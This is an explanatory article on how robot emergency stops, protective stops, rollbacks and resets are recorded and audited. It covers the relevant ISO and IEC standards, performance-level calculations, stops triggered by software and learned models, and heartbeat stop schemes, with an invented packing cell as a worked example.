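# Recording Robot Rollbacks and Emergency Stops for Audit

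## Stops, rollbacks and the records they leave

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that automatically handles tools or workpieces, usually in a factory or warehouse. It can strike or crush a person, so builders give it several ways to stop. Anyone nearby can press a red emergency button, sensors halt the arm when somebody comes too close, and an ordinary stop command shuts it down at the end of the working day. A robot that runs on learned software may also undo a motion that went wrong and try again, which engineers call a rollback.

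Stops and rollbacks leave traces in the machine's computers. After an injury, a near miss or a disputed shutdown, an auditor who was not present may have to establish from those traces what people and software commanded, what the safety equipment did and whether the arm stopped. The answer often depends on which computer stored the trace, because no single computer has data on the whole event.

### Which part of the robot holds which facts

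Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (current edition 2025) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes, together with its control and the means of programming it. A robot cell also includes the tool on the end of the arm, the workpieces, the task program, the protected space around them and the safeguards against injury.

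The planner or policy, the software that chooses the next motion, is at the top of the chain of command. In older cells, a programmer wrote every move in advance. A learned policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and joint readings, often with a written instruction, and outputs short motions. Engineers call a network that combines vision and language this way a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

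Below the policy, the motion controller turns each requested motion into commands for the joints and corrects them against feedback. The drives supply power to the motors. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, most industrial robots use electric drives, and sensors such as encoders detect the robot's motion. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots with learned software, describes the whole process as a loop in which new observations after each movement provide evidence of its physical effect and inform the next decision. A sequence of commands can look sound even when the robot has not completed the task.

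The safety controller carries out safety functions, which are those whose failure could immediately raise the risk of injury. It receives signals from emergency buttons and protective sensors, and it can brake the drives or cut their power. It doesn't need information about the task and usually has none. It produces different evidence from the motion controller, which is easy to forget when a manufacturer puts both in the same cabinet.

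| Part | What it can record about a stop | What it usually has no data on |
|---|---|---|
| Planner or learned policy | The images and readings it received, the motion it requested, its software version | Which safety input changed, and when power to the motors ceased |
| Motion controller | Commanded and measured joint positions over time | Why the policy chose the motion |
| Safety controller | Which input changed and when, which stop it started, when a reset signal arrived | The task, and the identity of the person at the button |
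| Drives | The loss of motor power, motor speed, faults | What prompted the stop |

Manufacturers divide the work differently, so the table shows only a typical case. In some robots, the policy receives a signal that a stop is in force. Without that signal, the policy may keep sending motion requests after the drives have lost power, and a log of those requests alone would make it look as if the arm were still moving.

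A button signals only that it was pressed, and a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening) signals only that a beam was interrupted. To find out who was there, the auditor needs witnesses, video or a system that identifies operators.

### Three kinds of stop and three categories

An emergency stop, or e-stop, is a stop that one deliberate human action starts in order to avert or reduce an emergency. The drive manufacturer Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function* likewise requires the trigger to be the manual action of a single person. If a program halts the arm because a camera has detected a problem, that is not an emergency stop in this sense.

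A safeguard, such as a light curtain or a speed monitor, starts a protective stop to protect people. According to the OPC Foundation, which publishes data standards for industrial equipment, the 2011 robot standard requires at least one protective stop function that builders can connect to external protective devices. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* describes the usual wiring, in which a presence-sensing device's output goes to a safety input on the robot controller and a change at that input starts the stop.

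A normal stop, unlike an emergency stop, is part of ordinary operation, for instance at the end of a batch. But the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions points out that the 2025 robot standards now call for a safety function for normal stops too.

Any of these stops may be software-defined, meaning that software implements its trigger, logic or signal path. A software-defined stop may or may not meet the requirements for a safety function.

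The stop category describes what happens to the motors' power. The categories come from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* states them for the company's own arms:

- Category 0 removes power at once.
- Category 1 brakes the arm under control and then removes power.
- Category 2 brakes the arm under control and leaves the power on.

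According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm continues along the path until it stands still. An auditor who wants to know how the arm came to rest against a box therefore needs the stop category as well as the arm's final position.

A record should state both the category of a stop and whether it was an emergency or protective stop. On the ABB controllers, the inputs for emergency and protective stops can each trigger a category 0 or category 1 stop, depending on the configuration. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the entry "category 1 stop" whether someone pressed the emergency stop button or a sleeve crossed the light curtain.

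The demand is the moment when a person, safeguard or program requests a stop. The stop time runs from the demand to standstill and includes sensing, logic and braking. Timing from when the brakes engage understates the stop time because it leaves out sensing and logic.

After a stop, a reset clears the stop condition and a separate restart sets the machine moving. People often treat them as one step in conversation, but different people may perform them at different control panels. An auditor would want to know about an arm that moves on reset alone.

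### Two meanings of rollback

Motion rollback means moving the robot back towards, but not necessarily all the way to, an earlier physical state after it has carried out some or all of a motion. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) describes a simple version for VLAs. A small added network estimates the probability that the current attempt will fail. When that probability exceeds a set threshold, a controller pauses the policy, runs the arm's recent motion in reverse and hands control back for another try. In simulation, this cut the failure rates of three policies by 19% to 48% on a set of long, multi-step tasks.

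The method reverses the motion the arm actually made, because an obstacle may have blocked part of what the policy commanded and the controller would otherwise try to undo movement that never happened. The arm still returns only approximately to its earlier position, and the rollback does not restore its surroundings. An object that the arm knocked over stays where it fell, and contact on the return journey may push it further. A "rollback complete" message could therefore badly mislead a reader about the state of the cell, even though the arm did retreat.

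Researchers use "rollback" to mean different things. In *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it means returning the robot to whichever recent state scored best for execution quality, which need not be the state just before the fault. In *RoboRecover* (2026), a test of how well policies recover from errors, "stage rollback" is an error in which the robot loses its grip or some of the progress it had made. An auditor who finds the word in a log has to ask the developer which meaning applies.

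In a version rollback, the operator returns the robot's program or learned skill to an earlier version, perhaps after problems with a newer one. This can happen without the arm moving. Here too, a single date can cover several events. Gao and colleagues observe that new network weights need validation before release, and that releasing them does not activate them on a robot. Likewise, a decision on Monday to withdraw a version does not establish which version the robot was running on Tuesday.

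### Log lines, event records and receipts

A log line is a single entry that one component writes as it works, such as a time and the words "safety input 2 open". Even an accurate line may be hard to interpret, since the reader needs the wiring diagram to learn what input 2 was.

An event record is the stored account of one stop, reset, restart or rollback. It combines the relevant log lines with the context needed to understand them: which device triggered the stop, what category of stop it was, and how the arm moved.

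A receipt is an event record with a digital signature and a link to other records, which let a third party detect later changes. Receipts are more developed for software agents (AI programs that act through other programs) than in factories. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling such agents, requires each receipt to identify the action, its context, the people and software responsible, the decision to allow or refuse it, and the outcome. It also requires that anyone with the public key be able to check the signature offline.

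A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record since signing, but the record may still contain a faulty sensor reading. A gap in the receipts also does not prove that nothing happened. *Notarized Agents* (2026) acknowledges that, under its own receipt scheme, an owner who finds an empty log cannot tell whether the agent was idle or acted outside the system. The same problem would arise if a robot stopped while its recorder was offline.

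### Why a learned policy needs action records

An investigator can read the line of a hand-written program that moved the arm, but cannot find a usable reason for a particular motion in the parameters of a learned policy. A learned policy can also be wrong without any component reporting a fault.

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review, calls this a silent failure. The software authorizes an action although the action is unacceptable in the true state of the world, or although the evidence is too thin to support it. His formula for this condition at time $t$ reduces to a short product:

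$$F_t = A_t\,(1 - M_t V_t)$$

Every term is either 1 or 0. $A_t$ is 1 if the software authorizes the action, $M_t$ is 1 if the action is acceptable given the true state, and $V_t$ is 1 if the evidence is sufficient. $F_t$ is 1, meaning a silent failure, when the software authorizes an action while $M_t$ or $V_t$ is 0. Including $V_t$ means that acting on insufficient evidence counts as a failure even when the action happens to be acceptable.

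His example is a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle, travelling at 1.2 metres per second. It takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres, so it needs

$$1.2 \times 0.25 + \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 = 0.95 \text{ metres}$$

A robot is sent to fetch a pallet, but something blocks its sensors' view and leaves only 0.8 metres of clearance that it can rely on. The planner is using an out-of-date map and proposes the move anyway. A filter for harmful instructions passes the move because fetching a pallet is harmless, and the low-level controller may accept the speed command because it relies on the same map. The mistake would show up only in a record of the map and its age, since the logged commands and speeds would look ordinary.

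Therefore, Or proposes keeping a record of every authorization decision. The record would include what the system observed, the action it proposed, its estimate of the surroundings and the evidence for that estimate. It would also include the limits in force, the decision, any fallback, the timing and the software versions. He argues that without such records, investigators struggle to tell whether a failure came from perception, the model, the controller or the environment.

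Or's argument is drawn from the literature. He did not test the scheme, and he published it as chief executive of a company, STATE16. But his central point seems right, and Gao and colleagues make a similar one with the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late. An entry that records only "missed grasp" fits all three explanations, and only evidence from the relevant components can separate them.

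Or's scheme records only part of a stop. Its last fields cover the decision and the fallback, and it has no fields for whether the machine reached standstill or who reset and restarted it.

### What an auditor has to establish

For any one incident, the audit comes down to a handful of questions:

1. Did a person, a safeguard or a program demand a stop, and when?
2. Did the safety controller respond to that demand?
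3. Did the machine reach standstill within its permitted stop time?
4. Who reset the stop, and who allowed the machine to move again?
5. What did anyone or anything undo afterwards, and did the undoing involve the arm, the software or both?

A safety controller can send its stop signal promptly while a worn brake lets the arm coast, so proof that the controller responded is not proof that the arm stopped. Measurements of the arm's motion show whether and when it stopped, provided that the clocks agree. If two clocks differ by a second, the arm may appear to brake before the stop was requested. *ETA* (2026), a proposal for robots that AI agents direct, therefore includes timestamp sources and synchronization in the minimum evidence for each batch of real-robot runs, along with a stop test before the batch and a record of supervision.

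### An invented packing cell

The following robot cell and incident are invented, including the figures. A learned policy controls a six-axis arm that packs parts into boxes. People work nearby, and a light curtain guards the open side of the cell. The curtain stands 600 mm from the hazard, the nearest place where the moving arm could hurt someone. When the cell went into service, its builder validated a stop time of 350 ms, measured from when a beam is interrupted to when the arm stops moving.

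A worker reaches through the light curtain while the arm is moving, and the broken beam triggers a protective stop. A colleague sees this and presses the e-stop 0.9 seconds after the beam broke. Someone later resets the cell, and the policy then issues commands to roll back its last motion.

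## What the standards require of an emergency stop

Four standards set requirements for a robot's emergency stop. ISO 13850 covers the behaviour of the stop, IEC 60204-1 the electrical equipment, ISO 13849-1 the reliability of the controls, and ISO 10218 robots in particular. Both designers and auditors need to know these standards. An auditor who doesn't know that a reset must not start the machine could see a log with a reset and a movement at the same instant and overlook the problem.

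Machinery standards come in three types. Type A covers basic concepts, type B covers one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines, and type C covers a particular kind of machine. ISO 13850 is type B and ISO 10218 is type C. Where the two types differ, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), part 1 of ISO 10218, gives precedence to the type C standard for machines designed and built to it. The rules in ISO 13850 therefore apply to a robot unless ISO 10218 changes them.

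### ISO 13850: what the stop must do

The current edition of ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), has been under periodic review since 15 October 2025. It applies to every machine except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. For the last exception, *Not-Halt- und Not-Aus-Einrichtungen* (2024), from BG RCI, the German accident insurer for the chemical and raw-materials industries, gives the example of a pump in a cooling circuit, where an emergency stop could set off a runaway chemical reaction.

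On every other machine, the emergency stop must be available at all times and must override all other functions in every operating mode. It must not interfere with other protective functions, such as freeing a trapped person or putting out a fire. In the packing cell, the learned policy therefore cannot override the stop once someone has pressed the button, whether the arm is packing boxes or a technician is teaching it a new position.

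The stop must then latch, meaning it stays in force until a person deliberately resets it by releasing the device, usually with a twist or pull. Until that reset, no start command may take effect on anything the stop halted. The reset itself must not start the machine.

These rules apply to rollback because, on any natural reading of ISO 13850, a command to retrace the last motion is a start command, although the standard was not written with learned policies in mind. If the packing cell's policy sends a rollback command while the button is still latched, the arm must stay where it is. If that command waits in a queue and moves the arm as soon as the button is released, the cell has failed the requirement, even though the policy behaved normally.

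Some movement after an emergency stop is legitimate. ISO allows the emergency stop function to include other actions that reduce harm, such as reversing motion, but the standard does not cover their design. BG RCI describes a typical case, in which a pair of rollers stop and then move apart so that a caught hand can come free. A designer plans such a movement in advance as part of the stop, whereas a policy that backs the arm up to retry a grasp is resuming its task. An auditor who finds movement after an e-stop should check the design documents for a planned release movement before calling the movement a fault.

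Only stop categories 0 and 1 qualify as emergency stops, and both end with the power off. The designer chooses between them in the risk assessment. An event record that lists an emergency stop as category 2 therefore points to a wrong label or a wrong configuration.

ISO 13850 also limits what a company may use the button for. The emergency stop is a complementary measure and cannot replace a guard or a light curtain. It depends on somebody noticing the danger and reaching the button, which took 0.9 seconds in the packing cell. It also does not count as protection against unexpected start-up, so a technician who climbs in to change a gripper cannot rely on it. BG RCI advises against buttons that need a key for release, partly because people misuse them as repair switches.

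Each emergency stop device has a span of control, the section of machinery that it stops. The default is the whole machine, but a designer may divide a long line into several spans if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly. The spans may overlap, but people must be able to identify them and should not have to think about the consequences before pressing a button. An audit record that says "e-stop pressed" is incomplete unless it identifies the button, since a button in the neighbouring cell may or may not have stopped this arm.

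### IEC 60204-1: the button and the power

ISO 13850 leaves the electrical details to IEC 60204-1. BG RCI identifies the relevant rules as clauses 9.2.3.4.2, 9.2.4.7, 9.2.4.8 and 10.7 of the 2019 German edition. The device must be easy to reach. It can be a mushroom-shaped push button, a pull cord or a foot switch without a mechanical cover, and the part that a person operates must be red on a yellow background. A main power switch may also serve as an emergency stop only if the operator can reach it and a category 0 stop is acceptable, because cutting the mains leaves no power for controlled braking. As in ISO 13850, resetting the device must not restart the machine.

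The standards set stricter requirements for wireless control stations, which many robots now come with. The machine itself must have at least one emergency stop. A person must be able to tell whether the wireless device is active, for example because it lights up, so that nobody presses an inactive button in an emergency. A lost connection, a flat battery or a reboot of the handset must not clear a stop that is in force. An auditor can check this last rule against the logs. If the handset reconnected at 10:42:15 and the stop cleared in the same second with no sign of a manual release, a person probably did not reset it.

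For the inside of the cabinet, BG RCI recommends relays with positively guided contacts, proven electromechanical brakes, and drives with one of two built-in safety functions. Safe torque off (STO) removes the power that could turn the motor, which corresponds to stop category 0. Safe stop 1 (SS1) brakes the motor and then removes that power, which corresponds to category 1. These abbreviations appear in drive logs, often without any mention of an emergency.

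In German, *Not-Halt* means an emergency stop, which ends dangerous movement, while *Not-Aus* means emergency switching off, which disconnects the electrical supply to protect people from electric shock. BG RCI notes that people in factories still confuse the two terms and generally mean *Not-Halt*. If an auditor finds a German maintenance entry about a "Not-Aus" button, it is therefore weak evidence that the circuit cuts the mains supply.

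The standards also cite different editions of IEC 60204-1. ISO 13850 cites the 2005 edition, while CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European adoption of ISO 10218-1, cites the 2016 edition with its 2021 amendment. For a dated reference, only the cited edition applies. If a certificate mentions IEC 60204-1 without a year, a reader cannot tell from it which edition the assessor used.

### ISO 13849-1: how reliable the stop must be

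An emergency stop that works in a demonstration may still fail in an emergency. ISO 13849-1, revised in 2023, grades this risk by performance level (PL), which runs from a to e and corresponds to a rate of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the safety function from working when someone needs it. For example, a relay contact that welds shut is a dangerous failure, but a broken wire that stops the arm unnecessarily is not.

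According to BG RCI, ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to meet at least performance level (PL) c. Engineers have used the following bands since the 2006 edition. The right-hand column converts each rate into an average time to a dangerous failure.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | about 1 to 11 years |
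| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The performance level (PL) applies to the whole chain, from the button through the safety controller to the device that removes power. A controller rated PL e does not make the stop PL e if the contactor it switches is not reliable enough.

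Four properties of the chain determine the performance level. One is the category, which describes the architecture and is unrelated to the stop category. Category B is a single channel of ordinary components, and category 1 requires well-tried components. Category 2 adds periodic automatic tests. In category 3, no single fault may disable the function, which generally means two channels. In category 4, the function must also keep working despite an accumulation of undetected faults. BG RCI gives category 1 as the minimum for a PL c emergency stop. For older machines, it considers a button and a contactor sufficient in the simplest case, and it refers designers to the circuit examples that Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) collected in *Functional safety of machine controls* for the German insurers' research institute.

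The mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFd) measures how durable each channel is. An MTTFd of 3 to 10 years is low, 10 to 30 years is medium and 30 to 100 years is high. In most categories, engineers count no more than 100 years for a channel, so that highly reliable parts cannot make up for a poor architecture.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. Coverage below 60% is rated "none", and coverage of 99% or more is rated "high". However, many faults in an e-stop button show only when somebody presses it.

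Common-cause failure is a single event that disables both channels, such as a forklift cutting a cable that carries both wires. The designer of a category 2, 3 or 4 system scores the design against a checklist of precautions and needs at least 65 out of 100 points. Single-channel systems skip this step because they have no second channel.

The German electrical industry association ZVEI points out that IEC 62061, like ISO 13849-1, sets requirements for the safety-related parts of machine controls. IEC 62061 grades these parts by safety integrity level (SIL), and documents for one machine often mix SILs with the ISO 13849-1 scale.

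### Why the number of presses matters

Buttons wear out with use more than with age, so their makers count durability in operations. Lundteigen, in teaching notes on machinery safety from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines B10 as the number of cycles until 10% of the components have failed. B10d counts only dangerous failures. To get from cycles to years, an engineer needs the number of operations per year, $n_{op}$:

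$$\text{MTTF}_d = \frac{B_{10d}}{0.1 \times n_{op}}$$

The factor 0.1 comes from treating the failure rate as constant. The share of buttons that have failed by time $t$ is then $1 - e^{-t/\text{MTTF}_d}$, and it reaches 10% when $t$ is about 0.105 times the MTTFd. The formula rounds this to 0.1.

Suppose that the packing cell's designer used 100,000 operations for B10d, a common generic value for emergency stop devices. (If the button's manufacturer publishes its own figure, that one should take its place.) The designer also expected 2,400 presses a year, or ten per working day over 240 days. The result is

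$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.1 \times 2{,}400} \approx 417 \text{ years}$$

That is already generous for a device meant for emergencies. But suppose that the operators find the red button the quickest way to halt the arm whenever a box jams, and press it 200 times a day. That makes 48,000 presses a year and

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.1 \times 48{,}000} \approx 21 \text{ years}$$

The button's mean time of 21 years is too short for comfort, because the button is only one part of the channel. The failure rates of the parts add up, so the reciprocals of their mean times do too. This example uses invented MTTFd values of 200 years for the safety logic and 150 years for the parts that cut the motor power. For a single channel without diagnostics, the rate of dangerous failures per hour is roughly 1 divided by the channel's MTTFd in hours.

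| Presses per year | MTTFd of the button | MTTFd of the channel | Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 417 years | 71 years | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
| 48,000 | 21 years | 17 years | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | b |

With these values, the channel's MTTFd falls below 30 years at about 21,700 presses a year, or 90 per working day. Thirty years is the lower limit of the high band that a category 1 channel needs, so the e-stop then falls below the minimum of PL c, even with no change to the wiring or software.

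Heavy use also shortens the button's permitted life. Assuming a constant failure rate is reasonable only until 10% of the buttons would have failed dangerously, and the operator should replace the button by then. That interval is $B_{10d}/n_{op}$, or about 42 years at 2,400 presses a year and about 2.1 years at 48,000. Designers normally plan for 20 years. Replacing the button on time keeps the calculation valid but doesn't restore PL c, because the 21-year mean time to dangerous failure already assumes timely replacement. To get back to PL c, the company needs fewer presses, a more durable button or a better architecture.

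A count of e-stop presses is safety evidence, because the design file contains the expected number and only a count from the running cell can show whether that number was right. The count has to be per button, since three buttons with 16,000 presses each wear differently from one with 48,000. It should include test presses, which wear the contacts just as much. It also needs care, because a loose wire can look exactly like a press. Emergency stop circuits normally carry current while the machine runs and stop the machine when the current fails.

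A very low count also deserves attention. BG RCI calls for a qualified person to test each emergency stop device visually and functionally at least once a year, and more often where conditions require it. If a counter has stayed at zero for two years, either nobody did the test or the counter doesn't work.

### ISO 10218: what changed for robots in 2025

ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine and is mainly for its manufacturer. Part 2 covers the finished cell and is mainly for the integrator, the company that combines the robot with its tools and safeguards. ISO replaced the 2011 editions of both parts in February 2025.

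The biggest change for stops is in the performance levels. As IBF Solutions explains, the old edition required PL d and category 3 for all safety-related control functions. Part 2 now has an annex that lists the safety functions of a robot application, each with a default level. An emergency stop and a protective stop are both mandatory, but the emergency stop defaults to PL c (or SIL 1) and the protective stop to PL d (or SIL 2). Limiting the arm to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm per second is also mandatory and defaults to PL d. A designer may depart from a default only after a more comprehensive risk assessment, with more documentation.

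The emergency stop button can be less reliable than the light curtain because the curtain is the primary protection and has to work every time somebody reaches in, while the button is there for whatever the safeguards miss. BG RCI observes that requirements for stops triggered by safeguards are often higher than for emergency stops. It calls for PL d and category 3 for the emergency stop as well when no available safeguard can fully cover the hazard, people often work nearby, and an injury could be irreversible. That advice is for machines without adequate guidance in a type C standard, but the same reasoning applies to a robot cell whose staff depend heavily on the button.

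The new default formally permits a less reliable emergency stop than the old rule did. This seems sensible as long as the safeguards provide most of the protection in practice. Counting emergency stop presses is one way to check, since operators who press it 200 times a day in one cell are evidently not using it as a backup.

The new edition also introduces two robot classes. Class I is for robots so weak that they can reasonably be judged to pose no significant hazard, and part 1 includes a test of the maximum force a robot can exert. Class II covers all other robots, which should be the great majority, including the packing cell's arm. According to IBF Solutions, the requirements for Class I controls are lower, usually PL b. That is below the general minimum for an emergency stop, so an auditor looking at a Class I robot should check which level the robot standard assigns to the emergency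 stop before reporting a defect.

ISO also lists cybersecurity among the main changes, but only where it affects the robot's safety. Part 1 has one clause on cybersecurity in the design and another on what the instruction handbook must cover about it. Someone who can change the safety controller's configuration over the network could lengthen a braking ramp or disable an input, and the next stop would then fail even though no part was worn.

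IBF Solutions says the new safety function for normal stops is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. The function should stop the robot safely, for instance without dropping the load. Operators who can easily stop the arm this way have less reason to press the emergency stop. In the packing cell, a normal stop button next to where boxes jam could reduce the 48,000 presses more than any warning sign. A log that separates normal stops from emergency stops would show whether it did.

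Part 1 excludes robots made before its publication, so an auditor needs a robot's date of manufacture before choosing an edition. In Europe, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), published on 7 September 2026, added both parts to the list of harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. A machine that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The same decision repeals the list from 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive, so the new editions provide this presumption under the directive for about four and a half months.

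### Which records the standards ask for

The standards do ask for a fair amount of documentation, nearly all of it about the design and condition of the stop.

Validation comes first because it establishes what the stop was supposed to achieve. ISO 13849 used to cover validation in part 2. According to the 2026 draft of a new part 2, the former clauses 4 to 12 have moved to the 2023 edition of part 1. ISO (2026) describes the draft as concentrating on safety principles, well-tried components and the faults that a designer may rule out. Voting on the draft has closed, but ISO still lists it as under development, so the 2012 edition of part 2 remains in place. An auditor looking for the validation procedure may therefore need part 1 instead of part 2.

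ISO 10218-1 has a dedicated clause on verification and validation, and a binding annex on measuring stopping time and distance. Auditors can compare later stops with these measurements. The packing cell's 350 ms applies only to the protective stop from the light curtain. The emergency stop button's signal takes a different path, so the file should contain a separate value for that stop.

The robot's instruction handbook must cover stopping, functional safety, maintenance, and abnormal and emergency situations under separate headings. According to the standards seller iTeh's overview of ISO 13850, the instructions must also require an inspection of the machine before anyone resets an emergency stop. If the packing cell's log shows a reset two seconds after the press, an auditor can reasonably doubt that anyone inspected the machine.

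| Document | What an auditor can take from it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Why the designer chose stop category 0 or 1, and any departure from a default performance level |
| Performance-level calculation | The assumed presses per year, the B10d value and the replacement interval |
| Validation report | Evidence that the stop worked as designed, with measured stopping times |
| Instruction handbook | How people should inspect, reset, restart and maintain the cell |
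| Maintenance and test records | When somebody last tested or replaced the button |

ISO 13850's general requirements for the emergency stop function don't include a log of each stop, and neither does BG RCI's summary of the electrical rules. ISO 10218-1 has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops and for reset, but none of its clause headings refers to event recording. The text under those headings could still require it, so a manufacturer who claims that the standard does or does not require a log should be able to cite the clause. Legislation can also impose duties that the standards don't.

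The gap is a particular problem for the performance level, because the calculation depends on how often people press the button. A company can meet all of the requirements described here without counting the presses.

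## When a stop made in software can count as a safety function

Software can be part of a safety function. In many robot cells, the safety controller is a computer running a program that controls what happens when someone breaks a light beam. ISO 13849-1 allows software in safety functions, and IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' research institute, includes programmable electronics among the examples in its guide to the standard. A particular stop's eligibility depends on what the builder can prove about every part between the demand for a stop and the motors. If any of those parts is an unrated tablet, the whole stop has no performance level (PL).

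A software stop commonly comes from a certified program in a safety controller, an ordinary program that sends a stop message, or a learned model whose output triggers the stop. A log entry that reads "software stop" could refer to any of these.

### Certified software in a safety controller

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop whose logic runs in a fail-safe programmable logic controller, an industrial computer built to detect its own faults. The button and its wiring contribute about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the controller with its input and output modules 5.0, and the two contactors that cut the motor power 1.45. The total is about 7.4, or one dangerous failure in roughly 15,500 years. PL e requires fewer than 100 per billion hours, so the design meets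 it easily even though the computer accounts for two thirds of the total.

Those figures describe hardware, where parts such as contacts wear out over time. A programming error is in every copy of the program from the first day, so ISO 13849-1 also has rules for how developers specify, write, review, test and change safety software. A builder who edits the program after the assessment can't assume the old rating still applies.

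The rating also applies only to a particular set of parts. Ding and colleagues point out that their own cell would need a new calculation based on the failure data of its installed devices.

RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)* is a good model for labeling a robot's stops. It lists the emergency stop as a category 1 stop under IEC 60204-1, with PL d and a category 3 architecture, and requires someone to press a reset button after releasing the device. A record can include the same details, plus the version of the safety program that was running.

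### A stop message from ordinary software

ROS 2 is a widely used software framework in which separate programs on a robot exchange messages. Any of these programs can send a stop message, and the motion controller can be programmed to halt the robot in response. Husarion's *Emergency Management Unit* describes robots whose web interface and gamepad can activate the e-stop through a ROS service, a request from one program to another. The robots also have a physical button on the rear panel.

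A builder can't claim a performance level for the path such a stop message takes, because an ordinary operating system may run the sending program late, the network may lose the message, and nobody has established how often either happens. ROS 2's "reliable" delivery setting resends lost messages but doesn't guarantee that they arrive by a deadline.

The delay in a software stop can matter on its own. Standard Bots' *Safety* gives a worst case of 600 ms for an emergency stop wired to the robot's safety inputs and 1,600 ms for one on a tablet or in a browser, and says the longer figure depends on the network. Even at the reduced speed of 250 mm per second, an arm moves 250 mm in that extra second. The company rates its safety circuitry PL e, including the e-stop circuitry and the digital inputs and outputs. An auditor would need further evidence to extend that rating to the tablet.

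A stop sent over an ordinary network can still be safety-rated. PROFIsafe, an industrial safety protocol, adds a sequence number, a time limit and a checksum to each message, so that the receiver can detect a lost, late or corrupted one and stop. Engineers call the network a "black channel" because the safety argument doesn't depend on it working. The devices at both ends, however, must be safety-rated. A developer can easily add sequence numbers and checksums to ROS 2 messages, but the ordinary computers at each end can still fail unnoticed.

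Suppose the packing cell's operators also had a tablet with a red stop button that sends a ROS 2 message to the motion controller. People would call it the e-stop because a person presses it on purpose. But it would have no PL c rating, and a flat battery would disable it. The record should call a tap on that button a stop request with no performance level claimed, and nobody should count it as a press of the wired button.

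### A stop decided by a learned model

A learned model may stop a robot because it detects a person in a camera image or predicts that a grasp will fail. Such a stop is not an emergency stop, and a builder can't currently claim a performance level for the model's decision.

Negri (2026), who heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, gives the reasons in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, slides for a workshop at MIT. He argues that the classical standards assume engineers can specify the machine's behaviour fully in advance, list its possible faults and validate it once, and that none of this holds for learned systems in large fleets. In one of his scenarios, a warehouse robot's perception accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months under new lighting. A hardware self-test would find nothing because no component has failed.

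He proposes requiring the perception system to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios. That would be a respectable result for a vision model, but it would still allow 1,000 misses. If one person an hour stepped into the robot's path, a 2% miss rate would mean 0.02 misses an hour, 20,000 times the upper limit for PL d. The comparison is rough, because performance levels are based on failures of the control system, and a miss can occur when everything works as designed. But the gap is too wide for a more precise comparison to close.

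A model's stop can still prevent injuries, so it should be used in addition to the light curtain, but it must not be able to delay or clear the curtain's stop. If the model sends its request to the safety controller, the controller's hardware keeps its rating, but that rating doesn't cover the function "stop when the camera detects a person".

The *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) for Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot describes a software limiter that reduces forces on the robot's body and states plainly, "This is not a safety function."

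| Origin of the stop | Performance level | Grounds | Label in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified program in a safety controller | The validated level of the whole chain | Component failure data, architecture, self-tests, software development rules, validation | Emergency or protective stop, with its PL, stop category and safety program version |
| Message from an ordinary program | None | No established failure rate for the sender, network or receiver | Software stop request, no PL claimed, with the sending program |
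| Decision by a learned model | None | Test results under particular conditions | Model stop request, no PL claimed, with the model version |

When a request makes the safety controller act, the record needs both facts. Otherwise a reader may credit the model with the controller's rating.

### How a heartbeat stop works

If the tablet crashes, it can't send a stop message. With a heartbeat stop, a program instead reports regularly that the robot may continue, and the robot stops when the reports cease. A timer called a watchdog measures the time since the last report.

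Spot has a well-documented version. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes endpoints, which are programs, usually on another computer, that can each stop the robot. An endpoint can set one of three stop levels. CUT removes motor power immediately. SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes the robot try to stop and sit down before it loses power. NONE permits motor power but doesn't switch it on. The first two resemble stop categories 0 and 1, and the most restrictive level from any endpoint applies. The sequence runs as follows:

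1. A program sends the robot a configuration, which states how many endpoints to expect and how long each may stay silent.
2. Each endpoint registers under that configuration.
3. Each endpoint checks in with its stop level and the answer to a challenge. The challenge is a number, and the correct answer is the same number with every binary digit flipped, so 10110010 becomes 01001101. (The real numbers have 64 digits.) A wrong answer does not reset the timer.
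4. The robot replies with a copy of the check-in, which acknowledges it, and a new challenge.
5. If an endpoint stays silent past its timeout, the robot settles and then cuts power.
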